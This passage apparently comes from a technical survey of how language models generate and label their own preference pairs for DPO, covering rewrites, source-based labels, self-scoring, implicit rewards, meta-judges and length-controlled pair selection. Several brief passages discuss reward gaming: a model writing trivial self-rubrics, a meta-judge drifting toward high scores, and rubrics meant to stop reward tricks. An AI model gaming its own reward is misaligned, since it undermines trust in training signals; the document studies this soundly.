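Hints can also give away the answer. DPO then makes the Generator more likely to state something it knew only from the hint. If the hint was false, this in effect trains it to make things up. To limit the problem, the researchers trained the Generator only on the half of the pairs with the lowest $\delta$, even though they had rewarded the Proposer for a high $\delta$. One round of this training raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on seven tests from 33.95 to 34.96, compared with 34.04 for training on the upper half and 34.65 for training on all the pairs. This ranking is consistent with leaked answers doing harm, but the differences are small. After two rounds the average reached 35.43, so enough of the unchecked labels were probably right for the training to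 help.

The third approach is revision. Constitutional AI already had a model criticise and rewrite its harmful replies. Using the original and the rewrite as a preference pair assumes that the rewrite is better. Zeng and colleagues tested this assumption on three off-the-shelf models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using three rewriting prompts and an external reward model. In all nine combinations, the first answers scored higher on average than any later version. Gemma-2-9B did worst, with its average score falling from 10.38 to −0.26 after one rewrite with one of the prompts. Training on pairs that treated these rewrites as the preferred answers would often have led the models to give worse answers.

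Zeng and colleagues therefore first taught Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite answers, using existing preference data with the rejected answer in the prompt and the chosen answer as the target. The model then answered new prompts and rewrote each answer three times. They labelled the original answer as rejected and the last rewrite as chosen, without using a judge. The external reward model agreed with these labels for 68% of pairs in the first round and 63% in the second.

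The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares the trained model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, still rose from 19.1% to 28.4% over the two rounds. When the external reward model chose the pairs from the four versions, the win rate reached 45.0%. Rewriting clearly produced some much better answers, but the last version was often not the best.

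The researchers also had the model write an evaluation of each version before rewriting it. This improved the answers less than rewriting alone, which the researchers attribute to the model being poor at evaluating its own answers. A mistaken criticism can lead a model to change something that was right.

### When the label depends on the source

Opposite instructions, hints and rewrites share a weakness that is easiest to see in a simpler method, which pairs an answer from a larger model with one from a smaller model of the same family and marks the larger model's answer as chosen. This method is based on the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than how good either one is.

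Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, compared pairs of answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B with an existing dataset of answers from many models, ranked by a language-model judge. They trained six models on each kind of pair, using the same prompts. The judged pairs raised every model's average benchmark score, with a mean gain of 2.2 percentage points. The Qwen3 pairs lowered the scores of three models, and the mean change across all six was a loss of 0.4 points.

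The researchers' explanation is that the label always follows the source, so any habit that distinguishes the two sources also predicts the label. If a feature such as bold text appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen answers and $p_r$ of the rejected ones, someone who looked only at that feature could guess the label with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

Suppose the larger model uses bold text in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Only the chosen answer has bold text in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of pairs. In another 34%, both answers have it or neither does, and a guess is right half the time. Picking the answer with bold text, and guessing when that doesn't separate them, is therefore right in 63% + 17% = 80% of pairs, regardless of quality. Collecting more pairs does not help, because the two models still use bold text at the same rates.

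Curci and colleagues found strong signs of this. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the chosen answer was longer in 55% of the judged pairs. They also trained a simple classifier on 11 style features of answers to school maths problems. The features included bold text, numbered lists and boxed results, but not length. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it scores a chosen answer above a rejected one when both are picked at random, was 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another. Models trained on single-source pairs also learned to rank the answers in them about 27 percentage points more accurately than models trained on judged pairs did, but they did worse on the benchmarks afterwards.

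This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because the researchers did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain. They did draw answers from nine models, still without a judge, which should make any one model's habits less informative. Average gains rose for three of the four trained models, in the best case from 0.8 to 2.0 points, but stayed well below the gains from judged pairs.

The same arithmetic applies when one model writes both answers under different conditions. If hints make the Generator use more headings, or rewriting makes answers longer, then headings or length will predict the label. *G-Zero* guards against length, the most obvious case, by discarding pairs in which the chosen answer is more than 2.5 times as long as the rejected one, and by using a version of the loss that averages over tokens. Two samples from the same prompt come from the same distribution, so any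 systematic difference in style between chosen and rejected answers comes from the judge's preferences.

### Whether the model should write its own answers

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of training EuroLLM-9B on answers from aya-3B instead of its own, with the same prompts and external reward model. The table shows how many points EuroLLM's average score on language tests changed after training on all seven languages together. The fine-tuning columns are for supervised fine-tuning on only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

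| Language | DPO, own answers | DPO, aya-3B's answers | Fine-tuning, own answers | Fine-tuning, aya-3B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 | +1.3 | −6.3 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −10.3 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −6.0 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 | −2.7 | −7.5 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 | −0.9 | −3.4 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 | +5.0 | −7.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 | −2.1 | −6.4 |
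| Average | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −6.8 |

The researchers conclude that the gains require on-policy data, but the table supports a weaker claim for DPO. EuroLLM's own answers did better in five of the seven languages, but by only about 0.2 points on average. Some differences were larger when the researchers trained on one language at a time. In Italian, EuroLLM gained 3.6 points with its own answers and lost 0.5 with aya-3B's. The source of the answers mattered far more for fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the answers, than for DPO, which learns from the contrast between them.

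The swap also changed more than the source of the answers. Aya-3B is a third of EuroLLM's size, and the researchers sampled its answers at a much lower temperature, so those answers may have been worse or less varied. A test with answers from a stronger outside model would help separate these explanations, but the researchers made the swap in only one direction.

Some judging methods also work only on a model's own answers. DLMA's score agreed with GPT-4 on 77% of the pairs that Llama 2 7B wrote, but on only 54% of the pairs in an existing dataset.

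In the *Index SLM Technical Report*, training on refusals written by people also had worse side effects than training on the model's own, though the report gives no figures. It suggests that the model gave the human refusals a low probability, so training had to force it towards them.

Their printed example suggests another possible cause. The prompt is a question about how to create a harmful computer virus. The human-written refusal is an apology and an invitation to ask something else, which would fit almost any question. The model's own refusal explains what a virus does, notes that spreading one is illegal and recommends antivirus software and backups. Training a model to prefer such a generic refusal as the human-written one could easily make it refuse harmless requests, whoever wrote the refusal. To separate the two causes, the developers would need to compare human and self-written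 refusals that are equally specific.

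## Getting critiques and scores from the model

When two answers come from opposite instructions, or one is a rewrite of the other, how they were produced determines which is labeled as preferred. Several answers to the same prompt have to be ranked, and a developer who wants the model to rank them can choose between four main kinds of verdict.

| Verdict | What the developer takes from the model | Work for four answers |
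|---|---|---|
| Critique and score | A short written assessment of one answer, then a number | 4 critiques, or 12 to average three scores each |
| Direct comparison | A choice between two answers, usually with a reason | 6 comparisons, or 12 to try both orders |
| Probability of "yes" | How likely the model is to say that an answer is good | 4 passes |
| Implicit reward | How much more probable earlier DPO training has made an answer | 8 passes |

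A pass is one run of the network over existing text. Writing a critique takes a run for every new token, so the last two methods need much less compute. The number of comparisons grows fastest as the number of answers increases, since 16 answers make 120 pairs.

### Scores and the wording of the rubric

Yuan and colleagues tried two scoring prompts on answers that people had written and ranked. One was the additive rubric they later used in training. The other, taken from earlier work, covers much the same qualities but describes five grades of answer and has the model choose the one that fits. Grade 3, for example, is for an answer that is helpful but does not read as if an AI assistant wrote it.

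They tested both prompts on the model they had fine-tuned only to answer instructions. Its scores put 65.1% of pairs in the same order as people had with the additive prompt, but only 26.6% with the multiple-choice prompt. The rank correlation with the human order was 0.25 with the additive prompt and −0.18 with the multiple-choice prompt, so the model tended to rank answers backwards with the latter. Training on those scores would have taught the model to prefer worse answers. The researchers think the multiple-choice format made it hard for the model to judge each aspect of quality separately.

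Training raised agreement further. The table shows agreement under the additive prompt for the same model, for M1, which had also trained on the judging examples, and after each of the two rounds of DPO.

| Model | Pairs in the human order | Prompts with every answer in the human order | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer only | 65.1% | 10.1% | 0.25 |
| M1, with judging examples | 78.7% | 13.1% | 0.28 |
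| M2, after one round | 80.4% | 14.3% | 0.33 |
| M3, after two rounds | 81.7% | 14.3% | 0.35 |

The 1,630 judging examples added 13.6 points, and the two rounds together added 3. The researchers suggest that the model judged better after each round because it had become better at following instructions in general. They may be right, but the test was small. If each of its 541 examples is a single answer, and each prompt has 2.85 answers on average, the test covers about 190 prompts and roughly 500 pairs. The gains would then be about nine pairs in the first round and about seven in the second.

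The second and third columns are also hard to reconcile. With three answers to a prompt and no ties, a judge that is right on 81.7% of pairs must get the whole order right at least 45% of the time, but M3 did so only 14.3% of the time. The most likely explanation is that M3 often gave two answers the same score and that the pairwise figure excludes those ties. If so, 81.7% is its accuracy on only the pairs it scored differently.

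The test used human-written answers from the same dataset as the judging examples, whereas during training M1 and M2 judged their own answers to new prompts. The 81.7% therefore does not measure the accuracy of the 10,906 self-labels. A later experiment with a smaller model, described below, suggests that it was lower.

### Comparing two answers

A model comparing two answers doesn't need a stable scale, because it can judge one against the other. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) attributes some of the disagreement between models' scores and their comparisons to a poorly calibrated sense of what each score means. SIMA's critic compared answers, although it could also see a reference answer.

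*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses a more elaborate form with two prompts. The first asks the model to list criteria for the request, each based on a stated requirement, an implied one or a likely mistake. The second gives the model both answers and its list. The model must decide whether each answer passes each criterion and which answer does better on it, then name A or B as the overall winner, with no ties. The second prompt also tells the model to ignore length and polish unless a criterion mentions them, and not to favour an answer because of its position.

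A model may still show position bias after being told to avoid it. The usual precaution is to have it judge each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and discard the pair if the verdict changes. This doubles the number of judgments. A developer who asks only once should at least randomize the order, so that a model that tends to pick the first answer when unsure makes random errors. If the greedy answer always comes first, the model will consistently favor greedy answers when unsure.

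The criteria a model writes for itself can also leave out a key requirement of the prompt. In a review that hid which model had written each rubric, *C2* found this omission in 17 of 80 rubrics from Qwen3-8B and in 8 of 80 from a version trained to write rubrics.

Rewarding a model for satisfying its own criteria also gives it an incentive to write bad ones. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that it could write a few trivial criteria that any answer would meet. This did not ruin the training in the paper's experiments, where a model rewarded only for meeting its own rubrics scored higher than one rewarded for meeting reference rubrics. But the risk is a good reason to finalize the criteria before the model starts training on verdicts based on them.

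### The probability of "yes"

A model that gives two answers a score of 4 may still consider one of them better. Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, which is short for Implicit Preference Optimization, recover that difference from the model's next-token probabilities. Their prompt for programming questions shows the model a question and an answer, asks whether the code is correct, functional and suited to the question, and ends with "Answer with just Yes/No". They do not need the model to write anything. They take the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its first token and compute

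$$s(x,y) = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}} = \sigma(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}),$$

where $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. The score depends only on the gap between the two logits. In one example, a correct Python function for Fibonacci numbers scored 0.67 and a faulty one 0.35. For training, the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.

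Garg and colleagues compared this method with the five-point rubric on RewardBench, a public set of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Across eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the probability of "yes" was higher for the better answer in 60% to 78% of pairs. The rubric gave the better answer a higher score in only 17% to 50% of pairs.

The rubric did so badly mainly because the models using it often gave both answers the same score, and Garg and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the better answer scored higher. Ties do less harm in practice, because the self-rewarding procedure discards tied pairs rather than training on a wrong label. The models also had no judging examples to learn from, while Garg and colleagues used an automated search to find the best yes-or-no prompt for each of four kinds of question. The test shows that the rubric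 works poorly for small, untrained judges, but not that they usually pick the wrong answer when their scores differ.

Some of the new method's results are also odd. On maths pairs, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) was right 98% of the time and Gemma 2 (2 billion) 92%, while the much stronger Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) was right only 56% of the time and Llama 3 (8 billion) 55%. Weak models are unlikely to be so much better at checking maths, so something else, such as a difference in style between the right and wrong solutions, probably made those pairs easy for some models.

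Models specialised in mathematics also did worse than general ones. Garg and colleagues suspect that the specialised models had learned to write out their reasoning instead of starting with a yes or a no. This problem is not visible in the score. If the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are 0.02% and 0.01%, the score is 0.67, the same as for the correct Fibonacci function, although the model was almost certain to say something else. A developer can detect such cases by checking that $p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}$ is close to 1.

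The researchers then trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with one round of DPO on its own answers to 4,000 prompts. With the yes-or-no labels, the model's average score on five tests rose from 50.8 to 54.4. (The paper prints 53.5 as the starting average, but that does not match the five scores it lists.) With labels from a separate reward model the average was 53.1, and with the five-point rubric it fell to 48.0. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the reward model's labels led to a higher average than the yes-or-no labels, 14.9 against 13.2. Each result comes from one run on 500 questions per test, so the gap between the yes-or-no labels and the reward model's is too small to show which is better, though the gap between the yes-or-no labels and the rubric is more convincing.

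### The implicit reward

If a model has already been through DPO, it contains another scorer, the implicit reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use it to label new pairs. Their method, DICE, samples 16 answers to each prompt and scores each one with

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,h(y) - \alpha\,|y|.$$

The first term is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log-ratio $h(y)$ from the DPO loss. It needs no judging prompt and no written judgement. The second term subtracts a penalty $\alpha$ for every character of the answer. Chen and colleagues added this penalty because the implicit reward strongly favours longer answers. Without it, the chosen answers in their first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. They searched for the value of $\alpha$ that brought this difference closest to zero, and with that value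 the chosen answers were on average 21 characters shorter than the rejected ones.

The DICE experiments used Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, both already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The table gives Zephyr's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after one further round of DPO with different labels.

| Labels for the new pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 12.7% |
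| Scores from 0 to 5, which the model gave when prompted | 15.4% |
| Implicit reward, no length penalty | 13.3% |
| Implicit reward with the penalty | 18.9% |
| Implicit reward with twice the penalty | 14.4% |
| Implicit reward with the penalty, half the pairs from UltraFeedback | 19.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards work better than prompted scores, but the advantage comes entirely from the length penalty. Without it, the implicit reward did slightly worse than the prompted scores. A fairer test would apply the same penalty to the prompted scores.

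Chen and colleagues also compared the implicit reward's preferences with GPT-4o's on 500 pairs. The two agreed 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 pairs. However, the 500 pairs came from DICE's own training set, where each pair consists of the answers with the highest and lowest implicit reward out of 16, after the length penalty. They were therefore the pairs that the implicit reward separated most clearly, whereas the other two models' scores played no part in the selection.

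DICE also depends on earlier preference labels, because a model that has not been through DPO has no implicit reward to use. Chen and colleagues warn that a badly trained implicit reward can make the process collapse. DICE calls no external judge while it makes its pairs, but it judges new answers by the preferences the model learned from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled.

### Whether writing a critique helps

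The two methods that use less compute don't produce an explanation, which raises the question of whether explanations are worth the extra compute. A language model writes from left to right, so a critique can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Writing the critique first can help the model avoid an error, but faulty reasoning in the critique can also lead to a wrong verdict.

Several results favour having the judge reason before it gives a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. On a multilingual version of RewardBench, the models averaged 84.5 with reasoning and 75.6 without. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* measured consistency, for example whether the answer with the higher score also won when the judge compared the two directly.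 Judges generally became less consistent when they had to answer without an explanation. On hard pairs, many weaker models became much less consistent without one, while a few of the strongest stayed level or improved slightly. A self-critic is often a small model, and these studies suggest that reasoning is worth the extra computation for such models.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that giving the verdict before the critique produced the most accurate judgements in five of eight settings. Models trained on judgements made in this order also did best. The critique agreed with the verdict more often in seven of the eight settings, but this is weak evidence of quality, since a model that has already named a winner can write a justification for it.

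The results conflict less than they seem to. The reasoning that helped the Qwen models was free to explore the problem, while a required critique is more formal. Asking for the verdict first may prevent a poor critique from changing a correct initial judgment. A developer can find out which order works better for a particular model by testing both on a few hundred pairs with known labels.

A critique can also improve the answers themselves, and it matters who writes the critique. In *LongDPO*, Ping, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained two models to write long texts, one based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the other on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. Each model wrote in stages, producing four possible continuations at each stage. An external judge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, rated the continuations from 1 to 5 on seven principles. The highest-rated continuation that contradicted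 nothing earlier in the text became the chosen one, and a random one of the others became the rejected one.

When a chosen continuation still had a low rating, a critic wrote suggestions and the model being trained rewrote the passage before DPO began. The researchers tried this step with no critique, with the model's own critiques and with critiques from the external judge. The table gives the trained models' average scores out of 100 for keeping to the requested length and for quality, which GPT-4o graded.

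| Critic | Llama, length | Llama, quality | Qwen, length | Qwen, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.1 | 85.3 | 79.5 | 85.1 |
| None | 85.5 | 86.3 | 81.8 | 85.1 |
| The model itself | 85.2 | 87.0 | 81.7 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.1 | 88.2 | 83.0 | 88.4 |

Self-critiques gave about a third of the external critic's improvement in quality for the Llama model and nearly two thirds for the Qwen model, but they did not improve length. Ping and colleagues conclude that the smaller models lack the knowledge to tell good passages from bad ones. However, the external critic was about nine times as large, so its advantage may come from greater ability rather than from being a different model. The experiment also does not test self-labels, because the 70-billion-parameter model did the rating in all three versions. It shows that a model's critiques of its own writing can be somewhat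 useful even when a better judge does the rating.

### Training the judge on its own judgements

In the self-rewarding procedure, DPO trains the model to answer, and any improvement in its judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds preference pairs that train the judging directly. The same model answers, judges the answers, and judges those judgements in a role called the meta-judge.

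The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned it on the judging examples from the self-rewarding study. In each of four rounds they used 5,000 prompts. For the first two rounds, the procedure went as follows:

1. The model writes seven answers to each prompt.
2. It judges every answer 11 times with the additive rubric. The average score decides which answers form a pair, with a rule that favours shorter answers when scores are close.
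3. For each prompt, the researchers take the answer whose 11 scores vary most, since the model is least certain about it.
4. The meta-judge sees the prompt, that answer, the rubric and two of the judgements, and decides which judgement is more accurate. It does this for every pair of judgements, in both orders.
5. The researchers turn the results into an Elo score for each judgement, a rating like those of chess players.
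6. The judgement with the highest rating becomes the chosen one and the judgement with the lowest becomes the rejected one, unless the chosen judgement is too long.
7. DPO trains the model on the pairs of answers and the pairs of judgements together.

Eleven judgements make 55 pairs, or 110 comparisons if each pair is compared in both orders. A round involves 35,000 answers, 385,000 judgements and up to 550,000 comparisons between judgements.

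Asking in both orders does not fully remove position bias, so the researchers also weighted the results. If the meta-judge picks the first judgement in 60% of its decisions, a win in first place counts 0.4 and a win in second place counts 0.6. They add up the weighted wins of judgement $m$ over judgement $n$ in a table $B_{mn}$ and find the ratings $\varepsilon$ that maximise

$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn} \log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n).$$

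This is the Bradley-Terry model again, applied to judgements instead of answers. A judgement gets a high rating if it beats many others, and wins over highly rated judgements count for more.

The researchers ran the same recipe without the pairs of judgements to see what the judge training added. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Round | Without judge training | With judge training |
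|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The final difference of four points is the paper's main evidence that training the judge helps. Most of that difference appeared in the fourth round, although the last two rounds used no pairs of judgements. On Arena-Hard, which has harder questions, the two versions finished at 29.1% and 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points. In the third round, the version without judge training had been slightly ahead.

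The direct measurements of judging are less impressive than the win rates. The researchers collected 170 pairs of answers from the original Llama model for which GPT-4 had preferred the same answer whichever came first. The original model agreed with GPT-4 on 56.0% of them. Fine-tuning on the judging examples, which had helped Llama 2 70B so much on human-written answers, lowered this to 51.5%. After four rounds, agreement was 57.4% with judge training and 53.0% without. By this measure, the finished judge was barely better than the original model and disagreed with GPT-4 on about two pairs in five.

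In a second test, each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 checked the choice. This is closer to how the method makes its training pairs, and most of the judges did better on it. After the second round, the judge with extra training agreed with GPT-4 on 61.6% of pairs, and the judge without it on 54.9%. Those two judges labelled the answers for round three, yet that round ended with the smallest gap in win rates. By the fourth round, the two judges were almost level, at 64.5% and 64.4%. Judge training may well have helped, but win rates did not follow label accuracy closely enough to show that better labels were the reason.

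The researchers stopped training the judge after two rounds because the meta-judge had become strongly biased. When two judgements gave different scores, it chose the one that gave the higher score in 63% of cases in the first round and 98% in the second. When the scores were the same, the share of cases where it chose the first judgement rose from 48% to 88%. DPO then trained the judge to give high scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones. The loop used no outside labels after the initial fine-tuning, so nothing could correct these biases.

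### Anchoring the critic to tasks with known answers

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, built such a correction into Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters that it released in July 2025. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a system for tasks whose results a program cannot check. Kimi's own account of the model includes writing a research report among these tasks, and mathematics and competitive programming among those a program can check.

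K2 first learned to judge answers during supervised fine-tuning, from a mixture of public and in-house preference data. In the next stage, it writes several answers to a prompt, then acts as critic and ranks them by comparing them in pairs, using three sets of rubrics. Core rubrics describe the values Moonshot wants in an assistant. Prescriptive rubrics are meant to stop the model from earning a high reward by tricks. Moonshot's data team wrote the third set by hand for particular kinds of request. K2 can weigh a rubric against its own judgment unless Moonshot makes that rubric mandatory.

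Moonshot anchors the critic during the same reinforcement learning, which also gives K2 problems with checkable results, such as a maths question with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. Moonshot keeps updating the critic with the results of K2's current attempts. If K2 starts to make a new kind of mistake, the critic can learn to recognise it from the checkable problems where it occurs. The meta-judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* had no such source of information.

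The approach assumes that better judgement on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that can't be checked. This is plausible for a research report, where the critic has to detect faulty reasoning and invented facts. It is less plausible for a poem or a reply to someone in distress, because judging these is unlike anything a unit test checks. K2 won 85.0% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, the highest figure among the seven models in Moonshot's table. But that result reflects everything that went into the model, so it doesn't show how much the critic contributed or whether the anchoring made the critic more accurate.

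K2's training used the critic's rankings as rewards for reinforcement learning, but the same critic could supply preference pairs for DPO. A developer would pair the top and bottom answers from each ranking and include checkable problems in every round to update the critic. A developer who does not train the critic can still use such problems to test it. If it cannot pick out the correct solutions to problems with known answers, its judgments on open-ended questions deserve little trust.

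## Choosing which answers become a pair

Once every candidate answer has a score, the developer chooses which two to train on. Seven answers to one prompt make 21 possible pairs, and most procedures keep only one. Yuan and colleagues and the more recent *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* both follow the usual practice of pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. When several answers share the top or bottom score, the LLM-jp-4 team picks one of the highest at random and up to two of the lowest. Like drawing extra samples, pairing the extremes guards against random scoring errors but magnifies any consistent bias in the judge.

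### Length and the rule that controls it

Length is the best-documented case. On AlpacaEval, answers from M1, the self-rewarding model before any DPO, had an average length of 1,092. The average rose to 1,552 after one round of DPO and 2,552 after two. (The paper gives no unit, but later work on the same test counts characters.) The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over those two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain.

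Even a judge with only a mild preference for long answers can cause this. If score and length have a correlation of 0.3 among the answers to each prompt, and both are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of four answers will on average be 0.6 standard deviations longer than the lowest-scoring one. The difference grows to 1.1 standard deviations with 16 answers and 1.4 with 64.

DPO can then exaggerate the difference. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, consider an idealised case in which the chosen answers to a prompt come from one distribution, $\pi_w$, and the rejected answers come independently from another, $\pi_l$. If a pair consists of answers $a$ and $b$, the odds that $a$ is the chosen one are $\pi_w(a)\pi_l(b)$ to $\pi_w(b)\pi_l(a)$. The DPO loss is lowest when the model's own odds, $e^{\beta(h(a)-h(b))}$, match these. Solving for the model gives

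$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta$ = 0.1 the exponent is 10. A type of answer that is 20% more common among chosen answers than among rejected ones would become about six times as probable relative to a type equally common in both. Real training stops well short of this limit, but in a self-rewarding loop each round starts from the longer answers the previous round produced.

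*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* counters this by treating answers with similar scores as equally good. A parameter $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how similar they must be. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, then

- the chosen answer is the shortest one that scores at least $(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min}$;
- the rejected answer is the longest one that scores at most $(1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}$.

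In an invented example, seven answers have scores from 2.8 to 4.8. With $\rho$ set to 0.2, each band is 0.2 × (4.8 − 2.8) = 0.4 points wide.

| Score | Tokens | Band | Use by score alone | Use under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 620 | Upper | Chosen | None |
| 4.5 | 310 | Upper | None | Chosen |
| 4.4 | 450 | Upper | None | None |
| 3.9 | 280 | Neither | None | None |
| 3.2 | 540 | Lower | None | Rejected |
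| 3.0 | 200 | Lower | None | None |
| 2.8 | 150 | Lower | Rejected | None |

Selecting by score alone would choose the 620-token answer and reject the 150-token one, so the model would learn from a chosen answer that is 470 tokens longer. The rule instead chooses the 310-token answer and rejects the 540-token one, so the chosen answer is 230 tokens shorter. The 540-token answer scores exactly 3.2, the limit of the lower band, so code for the rule should allow for rounding errors. If a rounding error excluded that answer, the rule would reject the 200-token answer instead, and the chosen answer would again be longer.

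The choice of pair also depends on $\rho$. At $\rho = 0.1$, the upper band would hold only the 620-token answer, which the rule would pair with the 200-token one. If $\rho$ is above 0.5, the bands overlap, and the chosen answer could have a lower score than the rejected one.

The researchers compared several settings in the fourth round of the version without judge training.

| Setting | Length-corrected win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average length in characters |
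|---|---|---|---|
| No length rule | 34.7% | 36.1% | 2,063 |
| $\rho$ = 0.1 | 35.5% | 35.4% | 2,005 |
| $\rho$ = 0.3 | 35.8% | 32.0% | 1,806 |
| Simple length filter at 2,500 | 32.9% | 33.3% | 1,982 |

The rule clearly shortens answers, but the evidence that it improves them is weak, since the length-corrected win rate rose by only about one point. The right $\rho$ also varies, and the version with judge training needed 0.4 to keep the average length near 2,000 characters.

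### How large the gap should be

In the invented example, the length rule narrows the score gap from 2.0 points to 1.3. The smaller gap does little harm if the judge can still reliably tell the two answers apart, which a developer can check by scoring the same answers repeatedly. Suppose repeated scores for one answer have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the developer averages three scores per answer, as Yuan and colleagues did. Noise alone would then produce an average gap of about 0.6 points between the highest and lowest scores of four equally good answers, so a gap of that size is no evidence that the chosen answer is better.

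The gap in quality between the two answers can also be too wide. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 answers per prompt from four models and scored them with an external reward model. For each prompt they took the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, plus those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained each model on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best results usually came from a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected answer two below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pairing gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about 3 points higher than pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. When the rejected answer was one standard deviation above the mean, so that both answers were good, the win rate was only 34.6%.

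Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one gave the lowest training loss of the combinations whose loss the researchers tracked, so they suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may also be so odd that the model learns little from avoiding it. A small self-rewarding run is unlikely to have this problem, because the lowest of four answers averages only about one standard deviation below the mean.

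For larger samples, Xiao and colleagues suggest using the best of all the answers as the chosen one and the worst of five random answers as the rejected one. They use the worst of five to approximate two standard deviations below the mean, but under a normal distribution it averages only 1.2 standard deviations below. The rejected answer's exact position may therefore matter less than avoiding the extreme.

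Requiring a large minimum score gap between paired answers can discard much of the data for little gain. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) raised the minimum from 1 point to 5, which cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815. The length-corrected win rate varied by at most 2.4 points across these settings. Clearer labels may have compensated for the lost pairs, or a small number of pairs may have been enough anyway. Each setting was run only once, and the judge was external.

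In a separate set of runs, the researchers also included a stronger model's answers among the candidates. Keeping only pairs that the stronger model's answer won was one of three changes that each lowered the score by 6 to 10 points. So allowing the trained model's own answer to win seems to have mattered more than the size of the gap.

Pairs with small gaps may still be useful under a different loss. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, split a public preference dataset into three groups by score gap and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Results were worse for groups with smaller gaps. They suspect that DPO on near-equal answers makes both less probable. Their method, MixDPO, therefore uses DPO only where the gap is at least 0.5 points and then fine-tunes the model on the chosen answers from the remaining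 pairs.

MixDPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO on all the pairs, but it did worse on Arena-Hard, with 16.6% against 20.4%. Its AlpacaEval result also depended heavily on the threshold. The win rate was 6.5% at a threshold of 1.0 and 3.8% at 1.5, almost the same as before preference training. These results came from training on answers written by other models. MixDPO may not work on pairs a model makes itself, since fine-tuning on a model's own best answers did not help in the self-rewarding study.

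The best threshold in one project is a poor guide for another. *ξ-DPO* (2026), which limits a gap calculated from the model's probabilities, needed a limit of 0.45 on one dataset and 0.90 on another to keep the same share of pairs below the limit. A fixed percentile that suited one dataset also harmed another. The measured noise of the judge is a better starting point. A self-critic that gives erratic scores needs a larger minimum gap than a strong external judge.

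*G-Zero* keeps the pairs with the smallest $\delta$, which does not contradict these results because $\delta$ does not measure how much better one answer is than the other.

### Requiring the chosen answer to be good

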